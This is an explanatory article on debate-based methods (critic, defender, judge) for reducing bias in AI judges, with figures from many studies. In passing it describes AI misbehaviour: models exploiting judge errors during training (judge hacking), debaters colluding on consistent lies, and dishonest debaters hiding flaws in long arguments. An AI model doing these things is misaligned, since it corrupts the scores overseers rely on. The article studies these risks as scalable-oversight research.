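# Evaluator-Defender Debate for Reducing Bias in AI Judges

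## How AI judges score answers and where they err

Evaluator-defender debate is a family of methods for correcting the scores that AI judges give. An AI judge is a language model that gives the final score or verdict on an output, usually text that another language model wrote. In the debate, one model, the critic, argues against an answer or the score it received. A second model, the defender, replies in support of the answer, and the judge decides after reading both. Several research groups have built designs of this kind, and the name does not refer to any single published system. The baseline for all of them is a single judge that scores an output alone, and its errors are the reason for using debate.

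### What a judge receives and returns

An AI judge receives a prompt containing the original question, one or more answers to assess, the criteria, the required output format and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a number, a label or a choice, often with a written explanation. Because the criteria are in ordinary language, a researcher can switch the same model from grading summaries to grading medical advice by rewriting the prompt.

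*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) distinguishes three evaluation formats. In direct assessment, the judge rates one answer on a numerical scale. In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In rubric-based evaluation, it checks one answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria, and the score depends on which criteria the answer meets. Direct assessment scores depend on how the judge uses the scale, so a harsh judge and a lenient one can agree about an answer's quality and still score it differently. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem because it needs no scale, but the order of the answers in the prompt can affect the choice, and the winner may still be a bad answer.

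The main reason to use AI judges is cost, which adds up when comparing many models on thousands of questions. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 20 graduate-level researchers compared pairs of answers. Each comparison took 7.3 minutes on average, and 10.4 minutes when the answers were close in quality. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) puts the price of one judgment by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-tier Google model, at about a tenth of a cent.

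Judges also supply rewards for reinforcement learning. A model produces answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model can then learn to exploit a consistent error in the scores, which is called judge hacking. Judging is also harder in training, because the answers usually come from one model and resemble each other. Feng and colleagues found roughly 200% more inconsistency in judgments of such answers than in judgments of answers from models of very different ability.

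### Five biases and their sizes

A scoring bias is an error that consistently raises or lowers scores, or that depends on an irrelevant feature such as an answer's length, position or author.

Position bias is a preference for the answer in a particular position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 judges pairs of answers in both orders and measured how far the first slot's share of wins departed from one half. The gap ran from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model for which one slot won about 69% of the time. Newer models are not always less biased. GPT-5.4 (0.083) did worse than GPT-4o (0.045), which is almost two years older. The bias also depends on the data. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.041 in that test, but on a set of news summaries *BayesJudge* (2026) records 908 order-dependent verdicts from the same model, 87%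 of them for the second answer. Scoring against a rubric does not avoid position bias, because the criteria also come in some order. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), balancing that order changed the top-ranked answer for 21–38% of prompts, even with the judge that had the least position bias.

Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of their content. To isolate it, Soumik used 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long and with no new facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. It ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which leaned towards the shorter version. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, ran a similar padding test and found that the bias fell from 0.547 in a very small judge to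 about 0.13 in stronger ones. Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias, with the correlation between length difference and verdict below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Their pairs were ordinary answers that differed in many ways, so a padding test is probably more sensitive.

Style bias means favouring an answer for its formatting or tone. Soumik paired plain prose with the same content in markdown, the notation for headings and bullet points. On the same kind of score, the preference for markdown ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of that preference might be justified, because formatting can make text easier to read. But on a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73–97% of the time. The human figure is rough with so few annotators, but the gap is wide.

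Preference for the judge's own model or model family is harder to measure, because a strong model's own answers may actually be the best. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own 2.94 places higher. Revealing which model wrote each answer slightly weakened the effect, which suggests that the judges respond to familiar writing rather than to the model's name.

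Judges also tend to favour answers from other models in their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four older open model families with no judge scoring its own output. They found that an answer gained 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points of support from a judge in its own family. This effect shrank by 61% when they added to their statistical model how predictable each judge found the text. However, some judges are biased against their own answers. Of 20 judges in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), 8 favoured their own answers, 9 marked them down and 3 were close to neutral. The bias appears well established, but its direction can't be assumed for a judge that hasn't been tested.

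Finally, severity and leniency are tendencies to score everything too low or too high. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges grade 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient judge (Llama 3.3 70B) scored 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe (Claude Sonnet 4.6) scored 189 points below them. On a separate set of English essays, the judges' averages differed by 15–33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

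### Measuring a judge against people

All 12 of those essay judges had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56. A correlation can miss a gap of 219 points.

Suppose human raters score four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Spearman's rank correlation measures only how closely the two orderings agree. When there are no ties, its formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an answer's two ranks and n is the number of answers. It gives 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse and about 0 for no relation. Here every d is zero, so the correlation is 1 even though the judge scores every answer one point too low.

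Two other measures catch the error. Mean signed error is the average of judge score minus human score, and here it is −1. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) squares each difference, averages the squares and takes the root. It ignores direction and weights large misses heavily, and here it is 1. A second judge that gives 3, 2, 5 and 4 makes a useful contrast:

| Measure | Severe judge (1, 2, 3, 4) | Erratic judge (3, 2, 5, 4) |
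|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Mean signed error | −1 | 0 |
| RMSE | 1 | 1 |
| Exact matches | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Which judge is better depends on the use. The severe judge makes no mistakes when picking the best of four answers, but with a pass mark of 3 it fails an answer that people would pass.

When the verdict is a category or a choice, the simplest measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the correct or human label. Cohen's kappa corrects for matches that would occur by luck: κ = (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. If two options each win half the time, c is 0.5, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. Norman and colleagues report a lower kappa, about 0.48, for 85% agreement on one popular benchmark. Chance does not seem to explain the whole drop, since even with three equally common labels the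 formula gives 0.78. Their agreement figure excludes pairs that people called ties, while the kappa apparently includes them, so the two figures may not cover the same items.

Accuracy can also hide which way a judge errs. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge passes. If 90 of 100 answers are correct and the judge passes all 100, its accuracy is 90% but its false positive rate is 100%. Pombal and colleagues found an example in code, where automatic tests settle whether a program works. GPT-5's verdicts matched the tests 97% of the time. But when code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code from an unrelated model.

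Consistency after swapping is the share of pairs for which the judge picks the same winner in both orders, and measuring it requires no human labels. The remaining share is the flip rate. Norman and colleagues found a median flip rate of 9% on everyday questions and 17% on harder ones with objectively correct answers. A flip may come from position bias or randomness. If a judge picks a given answer with probability p each time, regardless of order, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds one half. The older open models that Awuni and colleagues tested flipped on 55.4% of pairs, more than randomness alone would produce, so order must have affected some of their verdicts.

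### Why averaging removes only noise

Noise is scoring error that varies at random from one judgment to the next. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) models a judgment as the sum of true quality, a bias that the judge adds every time, and noise that is drawn afresh. Averaging k scores from the same judge reduces the variance of the noise to 1/k of its original size, because independent errors in opposite directions cancel. Averaging does not reduce the bias, which is the same in every score, so the severe judge's averages are still 1, 2, 3 and 4 after a hundred repetitions.

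The erratic judge's errors could be noise or bias. If they are noise, its average scores will move towards 2, 3, 4 and 5 when it scores the answers repeatedly. But if the first and third answers happen to be in markdown, the pattern of +1 and −1 could be a style bias that recurs on every run, even though the mean signed error is zero. Telling these explanations apart requires more than one round of scores.

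Sunkavalli had each judge score every essay three times. Variation between runs made up 7.8% of the total variance, differences in the judges' severity 16.7%, and consistent disagreements between judges about particular essays 14.3%. Averaging repeated runs reduces only the first of these, so most of the error remained. One or two runs were enough for a reproducible score, but even the average of three was less accurate than a second trained human rater on three of the four English essay sets. Yang and colleagues also found that repetition helped little, with a small judge's accuracy rising from 0.463 with one vote to 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five.

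The same limit applies to errors shared by a panel of different judges. By Arbuzov's formula, k judges whose biases have a correlation of ρ remove as much bias as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. Twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9 therefore remove as much bias as about 1.1 independent judges.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that noisy verdicts can bias a total score. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge gets a random 10% of its verdicts wrong, then out of every 100 answers the judge passes 81 of the 90 correct ones and 1 of the 10 incorrect ones. The reported score is 82%, and adding more questions will not bring it back to 90%.

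### Three datasets and the human standard

Three datasets recur in research on AI judges. SummEval contains 1,600 machine-written summaries of 100 news articles. Experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Topical-Chat contains conversations between people about subjects such as sport and film. Researchers studying AI judges use a small portion in which annotators rated candidate replies for qualities such as naturalness and engagingness. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing and mathematics, along with models' answers and people's choices of which answer was better.

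All three use human agreement (how closely a judge's scores or choices match those of human raters) as a proxy for correctness, but human judgments are uneven. Feng and colleagues cite agreement between annotators of only 63% on MT-Bench. They also found that about a third of human judgments on difficult pairs (0.332) changed when the answers were shown in a different order. People miss small errors in long answers and favour answers that fit their own false beliefs. Training does not remove the problem. Awuni and colleagues had three graduate-level researchers label 400 pairs, dropped one for poor quality, and got a kappa of 0.482 between the other two.

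Disagreement among human raters limits any judge's measured agreement, by an amount that varies by dataset. Yang and colleagues put the human ceiling at a kappa of 0.920 on one set of general questions, well above the best judge's 0.753. On a set of technical-support answers, the human ceiling was 0.562 and the best judge reached 0.620. When a judge disagrees with the human label on the second set, the judge may well be right.

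## Why opposing arguments might correct a score

Averaging repeated scores leaves bias in place because the judge sees nothing new, whereas debate adds arguments for and against the answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) made the original case for debate as a way to supervise AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly, with a human judging the debate.

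### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues propose a zero-sum game in which two AI debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which a judge picks a winner. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a liar will usually lose to a strong opponent, and training two models against each other should push both towards honesty. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

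In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never has to compare beaches, prices and climates. The debaters choose the line of argument they think decides the question, and the judge assesses its last step.

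Counting prime numbers gives a more exact version. Alice states how many primes there are below a billion and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again, and after about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. More generally, Irving and colleagues show that with perfect play, a judge who can only do quick calculations can settle any problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it directly would take an astronomical time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) later showed how much of a debate the judge must read. For a question that a circuit of s logic gates can answer, the judge needs to read at most log(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

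The 2018 paper also has a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of digits from random pixels, and 88.9% when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels. The liar had to name a false digit in advance. Without that rule, accuracy was 74.4%. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them, which makes this an easier setting than a debate in prose.

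### What changes with a single answer

In the 2018 game, the debaters don't have to lie, because they choose what to argue and may even give the same answer. Evaluator-defender debate usually assigns the sides, so the critic has to attack even a perfect answer and the defender has to support even a wrong one. The judge therefore learns little from the fact that the critic objects, and has to consider how well the objection withstands scrutiny.

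The critic also has no rival answer to use as a benchmark. When the choice is between Alaska and Bali, comparing them can reveal what Alaska lacks. With only one answer, the critic has to demonstrate a flaw directly, and the judge has to decide how many points to deduct. Both sides could agree that an answer contains an error and still disagree about whether it deserves a 2 or a 4, so debate has no obvious way to correct a judge that is too harsh on every answer. Length bias looks easier to correct, since a critic can point out that two paragraphs repeat each other and the defender then has to name a fact that only one of them contains. Irving and colleagues suggested a related test in which researchers pick a subject where people's unaided answers are biased and see how the bias changes as the debate gets longer.

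In the original plan, the debates take place during training, and the finished model can answer without one. A scoring system may instead hold a debate for every answer, between models that nobody has trained to win debates. The argument about what training would produce doesn't directly apply to such a system.

Still, later theory supports the one-answer format. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, recommend that one debater propose and defend a solution while the other looks for flaws. They illustrate this with code review. The reviewing model claims that a function returns the wrong value, and the coding model traces through the function to show that it doesn't. The reviewer then disputes one library call in the trace, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different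 version, so the judge only has to look up the version.

### What a defender adds, in numbers

Suppose a critic reviews 1,000 answers, of which 400 are wrong. It raises a plausible objection to 80% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones, which makes 320 sound objections and 180 unsound ones. This means 64% of the answers it objects to are wrong. If the judge fails all of those answers and passes the rest, it passes 20% of the wrong answers.

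The next case adds a defender that defeats 70% of the unsound objections and 20% of the sound ones. The judge fails only the answers whose objections the defender does not defeat. The last column of the table shows a defender that is equally persuasive whether the answer is right or wrong.

| Per 1,000 answers | Critic alone | Defender defeats 70% of unsound, 20% of sound objections | Defender defeats 70% of both |
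|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers failed | 320 | 256 | 96 |
| Right answers failed | 180 | 54 | 54 |
| Share of failed answers that are wrong | 64% | 83% | 64% |
| Share of errors missed | 20% | 36% | 76% |
| Correct verdicts | 740 | 802 | 642 |

The defender in the middle column saves 126 right answers and lets 64 wrong ones through. That is worthwhile if the two kinds of mistake are equally serious, but not if the purpose is to catch dangerous errors. The defender in the last column gets more answers passed, including most of the wrong ones, without making the surviving objections any more reliable.

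So a defender helps only if the defence succeeds more often when the answer is right, and even that may not be enough. If this defender defeated 50% of sound objections, 75% of the failed answers would be wrong, up from 64%, but correct verdicts would fall to 706, fewer than with the critic alone. To increase the number of correct verdicts, the defender would have to defeat less than about 39% of sound objections.

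### Four conditions

The middle column is realistic only if the critic finds flaws that the judge misses. If the critic objected to 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, an answer it objected to would still have a 40% chance of being wrong. The critic might notice what the judge misses because it is more capable or because it has information that the judge lacks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that when the debaters have no extra information, debate does not significantly outperform asking a weak AI judge directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to debate on tasks with checkable answers.

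The judge must also be able to check the arguments. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already thinks. A judge with that habit may keep a false belief whatever the critic says. The rules on what evidence debaters can show also matter. In the digit experiment, successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, probably because debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest debater could not show the blank gap that would rule out an 8. AI judges may be worse than people at checking arguments, based on the results of Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

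Then the models' errors have to differ. If the critic and the judge share a false belief, the critic won't object to an answer that repeats it. If the critic and the defender share one, the critic may attack a right answer and the defender may fail to see why the attack is wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the simplest case, in which two models assess the same claims without debating. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

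p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, they will both accept the same false claim 4% of the time if their errors are independent, and 8.8% of the time if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.3. Gorbett and colleagues measured a rate of 13.3% across 15 open models, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes.

Taking the critic from a different model family seems to do little to prevent shared errors. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgments from their internal activity, pairing models across families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly. In the formula, lowering both error rates from 20% to 15% at a ρ of 0.3 reduces the overlap to 6.1%, while keeping the error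 rates at 20% and lowering ρ to 0.2 reduces it only to 7.2%. A more accurate critic therefore looks like the better choice, though *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models also tend to make more of the same mistakes.

Finally, each side has to try to win. Irving and colleagues reject the idea of rewarding both debaters whenever both appear honest, because the debaters could then collude on a consistent pair of lies. The sides also can't be badly mismatched, because a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that its opponent can't refute. The 2018 proposal avoids this mismatch by having a model debate a copy of itself, but this also gives both sides the same blind spots.

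### Flaws that nobody can locate

A critic can know that an answer is wrong and still be unable to find the error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people, many about physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that was very hard to find, which they called the obfuscated argument problem.

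A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could reliably say which one to attack, range after range, could factor the number. Splitting the ranges further only produces more claims of the same kind.

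The judge then sees a long argument, with one side saying that a flaw is unlikely and the other saying that there must be one somewhere. Spot checks barely help, since checking ten of 1,000 steps at random finds a single wrong step 1% of the time. Accepting any argument in which the critic can't locate a flaw would let obfuscated arguments through, but rejecting any argument that the critic insists must contain a mistake would let a dishonest critic defeat long, correct ones.

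Barnes and Christiano doubted that the RSA case would fool a judge in practice, because the honest side might explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They found no similar way to expose the physics arguments. They also describe a general method for building such arguments. The debater picks a supporting claim that would be true about half the time even if the answer were wrong, argues that it implies the answer, and repeats. Eventually the debater either is defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything. For AI judges, this is probably a bigger danger with large programs and research reports than with short factual answers, which have few places to hide an error.

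### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues replaces the search for a flaw with a test of probabilities. A prover gives an answer and breaks its argument into subclaims. An estimator states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and says which. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that the judge can settle directly. If the prover was right about the direction, it earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error. Catching estimates that contradict earlier ones also earns smaller rewards along the way.

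Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can identify it. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and challenges 90% as too low, it gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Since nine of the ten are true, the prover's average gain is zero. The estimator can therefore prevent an average gain by giving each subclaim the right probability, even without finding the false one.

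The guarantees assume that an honest prover knows the answers to its own subclaims, that the two models have comparable computing power, and that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. A claim that most studies support a drug is stable if two thirds of them do, but a mathematical proof usually isn't, since one bad step can ruin it. When an honest prover has no stable argument, the protocol rejects its correct answer, so instability makes the protocol less useful but doesn't make it accept false answers. An early version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which invalidated its main theorem, but the July 2026 revision corrects the error.

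Even then, the guarantee for catching a dishonest prover holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The method can also require a lot of compute, because the bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims per round, which is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one requires the true answers, so in practice the estimator would have to be found through training.

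In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to do that with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 and the prover hardly changed. Many subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives the theory assumes and how the models learn in training, and don't regard it as refuting the theory. They also consider the failure structural rather than a product of small scale, but that is hard to establish without testing larger models. They didn't test obfuscated arguments. Still, the result suggests that the right incentives alone won't teach weak models to play the debate game.

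Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) have since found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The critic either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the defender loses, or picks a subclaim at random using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. Suppose the defender claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion that needs a majority. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false, so a random pick is false at least a quarter of the time. If the defender claims only 50 of 99, a single false claim could overturn the result, so the critic can object that the argument is too sensitive.

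With three levels of subclaims and a one-in-four chance at each level, one debate catches a lie at least 1 time in 64, so about 190 debates would catch it with 95% probability. If each claim had 99 subclaims, a full search would have to check nearly a million bottom-level claims. The guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only ask the judge questions.

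Both protocols treat the judge's ruling on the final subclaim as correct. This is a strong assumption for AI judges, whose errors are often systematic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the same kind of error in human judgment as a problem for future protocols. For example, if a judge tends to believe confident wording, a defender could learn to steer every debate towards a subclaim that it can state confidently.

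## A critic and a defender arguing over one score

The protocols with formal guarantees divide an argument into many small claims and have the judge rule on one of them. The scoring systems researchers have built are much simpler. *CourtEval* (Kumar, Nargund and Sridhar, 2025) describes one modelled on a courtroom. A judge scores a text, a critic attacks the score, a defender answers the critic, and the judge scores the text again. The models follow written instructions and receive no training in debate.

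### How CourtEval works

One language model plays all the roles, under different instructions. Besides the critic, the defender and the judge (which the paper calls the grader), there is a controller that starts the debate and carries every message, since the other three never communicate directly. A debate has these steps:

1. The controller sends the judge a text, such as a news summary with its source article, and names the quality to assess, such as coherence.
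2. The judge returns a score with its reasons.
3. The critic examines the score and disputes it as thoroughly as it can.
4. The defender reviews the critique and argues against it.
5. The judge considers both arguments and either keeps the score or changes it.
6. The critic examines the revised score. If it has new objections, the cycle repeats until the critic or the defender signals a stop.

Kumar and colleagues describe the defender as defending the original score, but its instructions are to assess whether the critique is accurate and to criticise it as much as possible. The instructions don't require the defender to support the judge's score, so it can reject both the critique and the score.

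The algorithm printed in the paper doesn't match the system described in the text. In the algorithm, the controller sends the score to the critic and the defender separately, so the defender never sees the critique and can't rebut it. The debate also ends only when both report no issue, whereas in the text either side can end it. The paper's examples fit the text, because the defender in them calls the critique too harsh. But anyone rebuilding CourtEval from the algorithm would get a system without the exchange between critic and defender that is supposed to make it work.

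Both of the paper's worked examples involve scoring a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. The summaries are of a news story about the footballer Jordan Henderson's new contract with Liverpool.

| | Human score | Judge's first score | Critic | Defender | Judge's revised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender prevails | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Critic prevails | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

In the first case, the defender gave up the judge's 3 and argued for a 2. The judge agreed because the summary had some basic structure and a 1 was too harsh. In the second case, the defender wanted to keep the 3. The judge sided with the critic because the summary left out the length and value of the contract and ended abruptly.

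Both revised scores match the human score. In the first case, 2 is also the average of the judge's, critic's and defender's scores, so the judge could have reached it just by averaging. In the second case, the average is 2.67, which rounds to 3, so averaging can't explain why the judge moved to the critic's 2. However, the judge's first score was too high in both cases, and the paper has no worked example in which the judge starts too low and the critic argues for a higher score.

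### Results on summaries and conversations

Kumar and colleagues compared CourtEval with two systems that have fewer roles, G-Eval and *DEBATE*. In G-Eval, a single judge model reasons through the criteria before scoring. *DEBATE* (Kim, Kim and Yoon, 2024) has a critic but no defender. Its critic is a devil's advocate, an agent instructed to criticise the other agents' arguments. Kim, Kim and Yoon hoped it would correct a judge's preference for certain structures or content. CourtEval's critic is based on this devil's advocate.

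The table gives average Spearman correlations with human scores. Kumar and colleagues ran all three systems themselves.

| Model and dataset | Single judge (G-Eval) | Judge and critic (DEBATE) | Judge, critic and defender (CourtEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SummEval | 0.517 | 0.592 | 0.621 |
| GPT-3.5, SummEval | 0.394 | 0.463 | 0.492 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, SummEval | 0.342 | 0.421 | 0.452 |
| Gemini Pro, SummEval | 0.290 | 0.424 | 0.446 |
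| GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | 0.622 | 0.685 | 0.736 |
| GPT-3.5, Topical-Chat | 0.414 | 0.497 | 0.532 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Topical-Chat | 0.380 | 0.469 | 0.507 |
| Gemini Pro, Topical-Chat | 0.322 | 0.444 | 0.454 |

CourtEval ranks first in every row, but a critic alone provides most of the improvement over a single judge. With GPT-4o on SummEval, DEBATE gains 0.075 over G-Eval, and CourtEval gains another 0.029. On Topical-Chat, the two gains are closer, at 0.063 and 0.051. CourtEval's largest gain over DEBATE there is for groundedness (0.699 to 0.794), which concerns how a reply uses the facts supplied with the conversation. That would make sense if a rebuttal helps most when the judge can check it against a source.

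CourtEval also beat ChatEval, a group discussion between models, which reached 0.524 on SummEval with GPT-4o. Kumar and colleagues say ChatEval did worse because its models tend to accept a wrong score once one of them gives a convincing reason for it, whereas CourtEval's critic has to object.

CourtEval's gains over DEBATE are strangely regular. With Gemini Pro on Topical-Chat, CourtEval's correlation is exactly 0.010 higher in all eight comparisons, which cover four qualities and two kinds of correlation. With GPT-4o on SummEval, it is 4.8% to 5.0% higher in all eight. Gains on different qualities would normally vary more. The paper doesn't explain the pattern or give error margins, so the size of the defender's contribution needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

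In a test with GPT-4 on a random 30% of SummEval, adding rounds of debate raised the correlations until the fourth round, after which they fluctuated around a stable average. Four rounds take about twelve times as long as a single judge.

### What the comparison leaves open

DEBATE is the closest the paper comes to testing CourtEval without its defender, but it is a separate system with its own instructions. A clean test would remove only the defender from CourtEval. It would also need a version that replaces the defender with a neutral reviewer, because the defender adds an opinion to every round and any extra opinion might help.

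The choice of measure is a bigger problem. Kumar and colleagues want the defender to prevent undue penalties, which means changing the level of the scores. But rank correlation stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount. The SummEval figures come from ranking each article's 16 summaries separately and then averaging over articles, so the shift could even differ between articles without changing the figures. The results therefore can't show whether the defender made the scores less harsh.

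The only evidence on this is the paper's error analysis, which shows that CourtEval is still too severe. For small errors in capitalisation or punctuation, it gave fluency scores of 2 or 3 to summaries that people rated 4 or 5. It marked down informal phrases such as "put pen-to-paper", which people accept in sports journalism, and penalised abrupt transitions in summaries that people found coherent. One summary, again about Henderson's contract, got a 2 for coherence from CourtEval and a 4 from people. Kumar and colleagues don't count these errors or compare them with what DEBATE or G-Eval did on the same texts, so the defender may have reduced the severity or made no difference.

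### What is being defended

Defending a score and defending a text can require opposite arguments. Suppose an answer deserves a 4 and a severe judge gives it a 2. A defender of the score has to argue that 2 is right, while a defender of the text would point out the strengths that the judge missed. If the judge is too lenient, a defender of the text reinforces the error, and the critic has to correct it.

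A role's name is a poor guide to which of these jobs a model is doing, because the same label can cover different procedures in different systems. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed judging systems built from several models and found that adversarial roles are mostly persona prompts, which instruct a model to adopt a certain character. CourtEval's defender, despite its name, is instructed to attack the critique, and its instructions don't specify what it should support.

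A third possibility is that the model under test defends its own reasoning. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) tried this in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, with nine models and 200 moral dilemmas that have no agreed answer. After each model gave a verdict, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the model's argument to a type on a list by the philosopher Douglas Walton and colleagues, then adapted the standard critical questions for that type to the dilemma. For an argument from consequences, an obvious question is how likely the consequences are. The tested model answered the questions, and two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored the answers.

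The judges assessed each answer, and the defence as a whole, on three criteria: whether the claims are reasonable to believe, whether they bear on the conclusion, and whether together they give enough reason to accept it. Of 6,778 scored defences, 18.2% failed at least one criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 54.8% of its defences and Llama 3.3 in 50.6%, while the other seven models ranged from 1.0% (GPT-5.4) to 12.8%. Llama's rate is partly due to misformatted answers that the software split incorrectly. The two judges gave the same pass-or-fail verdict on 89.6% of all defences, but they disagreed on 29% of Claude's. Both judges were also contestants, so the ranking deserves some caution, although when judging whole defences, GPT-5.4 faulted Claude's about as often as Claude did.

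Most failures came from hedging. Defences with weak grounds were about as long as those with strong grounds (a median of 738 words against 767), but words such as "might" and "perhaps" were about 50% more frequent in them than in the rest. Only 2.1% of scored defences outright contradicted or abandoned the original position. Hedging is a problem for any protocol that scores the quality of a defence. A model that admits a fair objection narrows its claim and may lose marks for it, because the scoring can't distinguish this from evasion. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge the problem and treat it as unresolved.

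Although the tested model produced the answer, the justification it defends may not be the argument that led to that answer. Henselmans and colleagues ran the questions twice, once on a model's reasoning before its verdict and once on the justification it gave afterwards. For every model whose reasoning they could read, the two used different types of argument in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. The earlier reasoning was also slightly easier to defend, by 0.008 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 for individual answers. Some of that advantage may come from the procedure, which showed the models their reasoning again before they answered.

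The test also has no right answer to compare against, so it scores how well a model defends its verdict rather than whether the verdict is correct. A model that is good at justifying things could do well with a bad verdict. Henselmans and colleagues suggest using the protocol as a minimal filter to catch defences that contradict themselves or rest on false premises. The protocol is also less than a full debate, because the questions follow a template and nobody replies to the model's answers.

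### A defender for student essays

Two other 2026 systems test the defending role on tasks other than scoring AI outputs. *MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied it to school students' essays that trained human raters had already scored on separate traits such as ideas, organisation and conventions (spelling, punctuation and grammar).

In MADRAG, the defender first lists the essay's strengths on one trait, and its instructions forbid it to mention weaknesses. The critic then replies with shortcomings only. Neither gives a score. The judge reads the exchange along with the scoring guide and essays already scored by people, one for each point on the scale where available. These examples show the judge what a 1 or a 3 looks like, which the defender and critic can't easily do.

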